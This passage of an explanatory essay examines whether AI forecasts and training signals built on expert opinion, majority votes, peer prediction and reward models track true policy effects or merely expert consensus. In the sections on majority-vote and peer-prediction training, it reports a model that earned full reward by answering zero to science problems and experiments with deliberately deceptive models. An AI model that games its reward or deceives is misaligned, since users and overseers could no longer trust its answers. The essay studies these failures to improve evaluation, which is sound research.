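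The ratings also make it easy to score well without knowing anything about guns. If 70 of 100 combinations remain inconclusive, someone who always predicts "inconclusive" will be right 70% of the time. An organiser could also ask for the probability that each law reduces deaths, but the ratings can't be used to score those answers in the 70 inconclusive cases, where people most want to know.

Most of this research also compares states that changed their laws with states that didn't. A third or fourth study can therefore raise a rating while relying on the same few legal changes and the same assumptions as earlier studies.

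### When a consensus forecast will do

A ministry can ask five questions to judge how far to trust a forecast of expert consensus as a forecast of a policy's effect. The table applies them to three claims, of which the first and third are popular on the left and the second on the right.

| | Capping rents won't reduce the supply of rented homes | Cutting US income tax rates will raise total revenue | Banning assault weapons will reduce deaths in mass shootings |
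|---|---|---|---|
| Is the claim about a stated outcome, with no judgement of worth? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do experts of different politics give the same answer? | Largely | Largely | No |
| Does the evidence come from methods that could fail in different ways? | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Does it come from similar places and times? | For large cities | At today's rates | From few cases |
| Could experts have settled the question whichever answer was true? | Probably | Probably | Probably not |

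When the Chicago panel was asked in 2012 whether rent limits in cities such as New York and San Francisco had improved the amount and quality of affordable rented housing, 81% disagreed and 2% agreed. Their answer fits long-standing theory, and there is also good evidence that doesn't depend on that theory. In 1994, San Francisco extended its rent limits to small apartment buildings built before 1980. *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality* (Diamond, McQuade and Qian, 2019) compared these with slightly newer buildings and found that owners of the newly covered buildings cut the supply of rented housing by 15%. It also found that the limits helped sitting tenants stay in their homes, so a city could accept the forecast of reduced supply and still decide that the policy was worth it. The direction of the consensus is a good proxy for the truth here, but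 the 15% figure is less likely to hold elsewhere because it depends on how easily landlords can sell or convert their flats.

The panel was just as clear on taxes, though its answer there leaned the other way politically. In 2012 none of its members agreed that cutting federal income tax rates would raise annual revenue within five years. Simple arithmetic supports their view. If a government cuts a 25% tax rate to 22.5%, taxable income has to rise by 11% for revenue to break even, yet people keep only 3% more of each extra dollar they earn. A cut from 80% to 72% requires the same 11% rise, but people then keep 40% more of each extra dollar, so higher revenue becomes quite plausible. The ministry can use the consensus forecast if its country's tax rates are similar to America's, but should ask for a separate effect forecast if they are much higher.

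The best forecast of what experts will conclude about assault weapon bans is probably that RAND will still call the evidence inconclusive in ten years. That forecast may well come true, but legislators couldn't use it to judge whether a ban would save lives. They need a forecast of the ban's effect, with a range wide enough to include both a worthwhile reduction in deaths and no reduction. The forecaster should also give reasons, so that people on either side can dispute them.

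## What AI models learn from signals built on expert opinion

A person who expects RAND to call the evidence on assault-weapon bans inconclusive can still tell a legislator what they think a ban would do, but an AI model trained only to predict RAND's ratings may be able to offer only the predicted rating. What a model learns depends on its training signal, which is the labels, scores or rewards used to adjust it. Developers can build this signal from published results, experts' ratings and verdicts, or agreement among models. Researchers have tried all three, but rarely on questions where anyone could tell whether the experts were right.

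### Forecasting trials before the results come out

Language models get much of their information about policies from published studies. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tests how well this prepares them to predict the results of new studies. Vivalt gave six models the plans that researchers registered before running their studies, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. She used only papers whose findings first became public in 2026, after the tested model's training data ended, and the models couldn't search the web. The main sample has 1,459 effects from 36 papers, on subjects such as school phone bans, AI tutoring and job-search help.

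The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could be tested only on the 862 effects that came out from May onwards. The table compares its forecasts with those of a simple rule that predicts the average effect in all the other papers.

| | Median error | Mean error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 SD | 0.098 SD | 0.021 |
| Average of the other papers | 0.082 SD | 0.122 SD | 0.035 |

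Part of the squared error comes from chance variation in the studies, which no forecaster could predict. Where Vivalt had the standard errors needed to subtract that part, the remaining squared error was 0.015 for Astra and 0.032 for the simple rule.

As a harder comparison, she also used an older collection of development programmes to check how well a meta-analysis predicts the next study of the same programme. The mean squared error was 0.095, but the effects in that collection were larger than in the new sample. After she rescaled them to match, the error fell to 0.035, and Astra's advantage was no longer statistically significant.

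Each model also gave a range that was supposed to contain the reported result 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time, while GPT-5.1's did so only 65% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so a ministry could treat a wide range as a warning.

This is good evidence that models can predict the results of careful trials, but little evidence of what they do with a biased literature. Of the 39 papers that Vivalt started with, 37 used randomised designs, and the researchers had registered all of them. The reported result of such a trial should be close to the true effect plus noise. A model that predicts reported results would therefore give almost the same answers as one that predicts true effects, and get almost the same score.

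Even in registered trials, researchers have some choice about which results to report. Vivalt drew 14,103 questions from the tra trials' plans but could match only 5,307 to a number in the finished papers. Many of the rest may have been too detailed to include in a paper. But if some researchers left out disappointing results, a model would score best by predicting what researchers choose to report.

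One of her figures counts against the simplest worry, that models just repeat exaggerated estimates. When one Astra forecast was 0.10 SD higher than another, the reported effect was on average about 0.086 SD higher. If Astra had been doubling every effect, the difference would have been about 0.05 SD. But this check can't detect exaggeration by a constant amount, because adding 0.10 SD to every forecast leaves the differences between them unchanged.

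### Strong correlations can hide exaggerated effects

Vivalt cites earlier work by Ashokkumar and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026, which did find exaggeration. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and about 119,000 participants. They had GPT-4, now an old model, simulate how people would respond in each version of an experiment, and took the difference in simulated responses between versions as the predicted effect.

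GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation stayed high for experiments that weren't yet public when the model's training data ended, so it wasn't just remembering results. But the predicted effects were systematically too large.

A correlation stays the same even if a model doubles every effect it predicts. A ministry could still use such predictions to rank programmes, as it could with exaggerated pooled estimates, but not to decide whether any programme is worth its cost.

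GPT-4 may have learned the exaggeration from published studies, or its simulated people may have reacted to messages more uniformly than real people do. Better training data would help with the first problem, while changing how the forecast is requested might be enough to fix the second.

### Predicting where a paper will appear

Expert judgement is easier to collect than trial results, and journals have been recording it for decades. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models in eight fields to predict which of four prestige tiers a paper's journal belonged to. The models saw a short pitch containing the research question and the theory behind it, with the methods, results, and author and journal names removed.

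Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The accuracy of the best model in each field ranged from 55% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, Gong and colleagues also asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to sort the pitches. The experts' majority vote was right 41.6% of the time when it wasn't tied, compared with 59.2% for the best trained model. Eleven leading AI models without this training averaged 31.1%.

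The trained models made these predictions without access to any results. Two papers with the same pitch would get the same prediction, even if one later reported a real effect and the other a false one. A model can therefore become very good at predicting a field's decisions while learning little about which findings are true.

The models' confidence was informative too. On the tenth of pitches where they were most confident, they were right 94.6% of the time on average. This is confidence about where the paper will appear, though a user could easily mistake it for confidence that the idea is correct. Gong and colleagues call journal tier a proxy for a field's evaluation rather than a measure of merit, and warn that models may inherit a preference for incremental work and dominant schools of thought.

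Labels like these also go out of date. A model trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 was right 46.7% of the time on articles published after June 2025, compared with 58.3% for the same kind of model trained on recent papers. The model trained on the older papers predicted the top tier about 50% too often, which Gong and colleagues attribute to growing competition for space in the best journals.

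Signals built on expert opinion are cheap. Training three models for each of eight fields took about $80 in fees and 72 hours on a specialised chip. A developer could not buy eight large policy trials for that, so expert decisions are likely to make up far more of the training signal than trial results.

### What scientists find probable

Bao and colleagues had AI models generate hypotheses based on scientists' own recent papers, then asked the scientists to rate each hypothesis on several qualities, including its probability of being true. In total, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

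The researchers used these ratings to train a reward model, which scores other models' answers for use in training. Given two hypotheses rated by the same scientist, it picked the one the scientist thought more probable 67% of the time, in both biology and social science. The best ready-made reward model did so 55% of the time. In conference reviews, Bao and colleagues found that two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time.

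Nobody tested the hypotheses, so the 67% figure measures agreement with scientists. The scientists also tended to rate a hypothesis as more probable when it resembled their own. This could be good judgement, because people usually have reasons for the hypotheses they work on, or it could be favouritism. The reward model will learn the preference in either case.

Suppose 80% of the scientists in a field belong to one school of thought, and each rates that school's ideas as more probable. A reward model trained on the field's ratings will also favour those ideas, whether or not the school is right. If developers then use it to train a model that proposes research, the minority school will get fewer new ideas to test, much as favouritism in promotion leaves it with fewer researchers.

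### What counted as true in a debate study

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, seem to use a firmer standard. They scored 68 people's judgements of whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false. Half of the participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, and in others a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side.

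Judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after the debates, but fell from 61% to 60% after they heard a single adviser. Only 49% of the judges who began with the right answer kept it after a single adviser argued against it.

The labels came from a dataset called CheckCOVID, in which experts had checked claims against journal articles, so a claim counted as "true" if the experts found that the articles supported it. Rahman and colleagues also tried claims about the climate from Climate-FEVER, though only with AI judges. Climate-FEVER's annotators compared claims with sentences from Wikipedia. With either dataset, a judge who correctly rejected a mistake in the sources would have lost points.

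For most claims this probably makes no difference. One example in the paper is the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical masks, which few experts would dispute. But experts sometimes get things wrong in an emergency. In March 2020 the World Health Organization announced as fact that COVID-19 was not airborne, and later changed its position.

Rahman and colleagues tried to leave out claims whose answers might change over time. This was sensible because it made the labels more reliable, but it also removed many of the claims that could have shown whether debate helps people recognise when a consensus is mistaken. The study is good evidence that debate moves people towards what the scientific literature supports, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the literature is wrong.

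AI judges given the demographic details and beliefs of the human participants did even better after a debate, at 78.5%. Their answers were also scored on whether they matched the literature. A later paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), is less encouraging about weaker AI judges.

### Rewarding the most common answer

Developers can avoid the cost of expert labels by rewarding a model for agreeing with itself. They sample several answers to the same question and reward each one that matches the most common answer. *SeRL* (2025) argues that this majority-vote reward doesn't require known correct answers and that, after training, a single answer should be about as accurate as the majority of many answers was before.

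Suppose a model answers each of 100 yes-or-no questions many times. On 70 of them, it is right 60% of the time, and on the other 30, only 40% of the time. Its average accuracy is 54%. If training teaches the model always to give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 70%. But it now gets the other 30 questions wrong every time, and users can no longer tell from varying answers that it was unsure.

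*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states as a proposition that, as training continues, the probability of the answer the model initially favoured approaches 100%, whether or not it is correct. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes this process as a race between the leading answers, in which one can become locked in.

Training can also make the model worse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that learned to answer "0" to science problems. In one, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave zero as its final answer. It received the full reward because all its other attempts also ended in zero. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), a model trained on competition mathematics became much more consistent without becoming more accurate.

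*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain when a majority vote can replace checked answers as a reward. It examines whether the errors in the two kinds of reward share a component across many questions. Unrelated errors will mostly cancel, as in a meta-analysis, but shared ones will not. Policy questions seem likely to produce shared errors, because a model trained on many exaggerated estimates will tend to exaggerate in its answers to all such questions.

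### Peer prediction with language models

A majority vote can never reward a correct minority, but peer prediction sometimes can, as the Bayesian truth serum did with human experts. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted a related method for language models. A small model, called the expert, estimates the probability of an answer that one model has given. It then reads another model's answer to the same question and estimates the probability again. The score goes to the model whose answer it read:

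score = log(probability after reading / probability before reading)

If the answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 50%, the score is +0.92. If it misleads the expert and the estimate falls to 10%, the score is −0.69.

To test the method, Qiu and colleagues first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. The expert had 135 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the model they trained had 8 billion. A 7-billion-parameter model that simply judged the answers did less well.

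This result is impressive, but the method's mathematical guarantee covers only honesty. Under its assumptions, models do best by reporting their own private answers, right or wrong. The deceptive model had presumably kept many correct answers from its earlier training, so making it honest also made it accurate. A model that has only ever learned an exaggerated effect has no more accurate answer to report. If the other models learned the same exaggeration, its honest report will help predict theirs and earn a good score, as in reciprocal scoring.

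The results also varied by subject. The correlation between scores and accuracy was about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the method resists deception better in science and mathematics because models' starting assumptions differ less there. The method would probably be less resistant to deception on disputed policies.

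Another weakness appeared when the number of deceptive models in a group of four varied. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive models outscored the honest ones once half the group was deceptive. Scoring worked better with a much smaller expert, though results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive. A biased literature could create a similar majority without deliberate deception.

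### Whether a model can do better than its labels

A model can become more accurate than the teacher that labeled its training data if the teacher's mistakes follow no pattern. In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which Rahman and colleagues cite as evidence that models can learn from weaker signals. They had a small model label a set of questions, some of them incorrectly, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. The strong model usually became more accurate than the small one, but less accurate than when it was trained on correct labels.

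The measure of success was the share of the gap that the strong model closed. If the small model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% with correct labels and 75% with the small model's labels, the strong model has closed half of the 30-point gap between 60% and 90%.

Burns and colleagues also pointed out that future models might imitate human mistakes more easily than their strong model imitated the small model's mistakes. Models learn from a vast amount of human writing, which already contains many of them. When published estimates of an effect are exaggerated, for example, the training data includes both the estimates and the arguments for believing them.

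In the journal study, Gong and colleagues' models were better than most individual experts, and better than the experts' majority vote, at predicting what the field as a whole had decided. This success is easy to overstate. Although these experts help to produce the labels, outperforming them on this test does not show that the models could correct a wrong label.

Researchers have also tried to find out what a model treats as true by using probes, which are simple programs that read the model's internal activity. One method looks for a pattern in that activity that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation, since if one is true the other must be false. This method doesn't require people to label statements as true or false.

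In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues showed that many features besides truth take opposite values for a claim and its negation. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to a text, a probe trained to find such a feature could pick up Alice's opinion instead of the correct answer. Expert opinion also has this property, because a panel that endorses a claim will normally reject its negation. The probe could therefore be reading either the model's estimate of a policy's effect or its prediction of what economists think.

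*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) describes a later method that looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each one from the others. Training on these labels worked about as well as training on correct ones on several standard tests. But the method depends on the right concept already being prominent in the model. On a policy question, "what most studies found" might be more prominent than "what the policy does", and both would produce labels that fit together well.

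### When forecasts change the consensus

Experts will also read AI forecasts and may change their minds because of them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies predictions that affect the outcomes they predict, and calls a prediction stable if it is still the best one after the world has responded to it. If developers keep retraining a model on the outcomes, and the world doesn't respond too strongly, the model will settle on a stable prediction.

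Suppose a field's pooled estimate is 0.15 SD, and a model forecasts that it will stay there. Researchers then improve their methods, and their new evidence correctly points to 0.05 SD. But experts also give the forecast some weight when they update their estimate. After each update, developers retrain the model to predict the new consensus.

| Weight that experts give the forecast | Consensus after one round | Consensus after three rounds | Error in the first forecast of the consensus |
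|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 SD | 0.05 SD | 0.10 SD |
| Half | 0.10 SD | 0.06 SD | 0.05 SD |
| 90% | 0.14 SD | 0.12 SD | 0.01 SD |
| All | 0.15 SD | 0.15 SD | 0 |

The more the experts trust the forecast, the better it scores and the longer any error takes to correct. If they trust it completely, they will conclude whatever it predicts. Organisers could prevent this by keeping forecasts sealed until the experts have reported their conclusions, but then nobody could use the forecasts in the meantime. Scoring against a randomised trial is safer, because a forecast is unlikely to change which participants find jobs, though it could still affect how researchers analyse the results.

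The example assumes that the new evidence is unbiased. If researchers use AI to choose hypotheses and write papers, the evidence may change too. Bao and colleagues found that all 26 models they asked to propose hypotheses proposed null hypotheses, which predict no effect or difference, less often than scientists did. They suggest this is because null results are rare in the published text the models learn from.

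They also searched the abstracts of about 39 million papers for claims of no effect. The share of papers without any such claim had been falling, but it rose in medicine and social science after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. From 2010 to 2025, the share averaged 74% in medicine and 77% in social science.

Bao and colleagues blame language models for the reversal. The timing fits, but a comparison of papers before and after 2022 can't rule out other changes in those years as the cause. The count also covers only abstracts, so researchers may be finding as many null results as before but mentioning them less prominently. Even a change confined to abstracts would affect the next generation of models, which will learn from them.

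The researchers used a simulation to show how much damage the loop could do. They measured a field's knowledge as one minus the average squared error of its estimates. With heavy AI use, this measure was 0.76 if AI didn't suppress null results and 0.47 if it did. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions that using more AI suppresses more null results and makes studies' errors more alike. The real size of the effect is still unknown.

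### A test that could tell the models apart

To find out whether a model predicts experts' conclusions or true effects, researchers need questions on which the two differ. They could collect cases in which a much better study later contradicted a literature's pooled estimate, and test a model whose training data ended before that study. They should also include cases in which a later study confirmed the estimate, so that a model can't do well just by predicting that every estimate is wrong.

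Suppose the literatures on programmes A and B each have a pooled estimate of 0.15 SD. A large preregistered trial later finds 0.05 SD for A and 0.15 SD for B. The table shows what different models would predict before the trial.

| What the model has learned to do | Forecast for programme A | Forecast for programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the literature | 0.15 SD | 0.15 SD |
| Take a third off every estimate | 0.10 SD | 0.10 SD |
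| Estimate the effect | About 0.05 SD | About 0.15 SD |

The test should also phrase the question as a ministry would, because a model may forecast 0.05 SD for programme A only when the question mentions a trial.

It would take few questions to distinguish a model that predicts effects from one that repeats the literature if the literature were as biased as it was on the 15 psychology topics. Pooled estimates on those topics exceeded the replications by 0.26 SD on average. Suppose the effect-predicting model typically misses the later result by 0.16 SD, about as much as the best statistical correction did on the same topics. Its advantage over the other model would then reach twice the standard error after about six independent topics. With a bias of 0.10 SD, it would take about 41.

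Those 15 topics are no use for testing current models, which were probably trained on reports of the replications. The 2026 project that tried to replicate 274 claims from the social and behavioural sciences might work for older models. GPT-5.1's knowledge, for example, ends in September 2024, according to Vivalt, though researchers would have to check that no results had leaked before then.

Neither Vivalt nor Ashokkumar and colleagues ran this test. Vivalt kept the results from the models but didn't select trials that contradicted an earlier literature. Ashokkumar and colleagues came closer by examining whether GPT-4's predictions could help identify findings that need replicating, but their main archive consists of preregistered experiments, not literatures that later studies overturned. The other studies of expert judgement scored models or people against journal placements, scientists'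 ratings or fact-checkers' labels, so a model that repeated the experts' mistakes would have scored better than one that corrected them.
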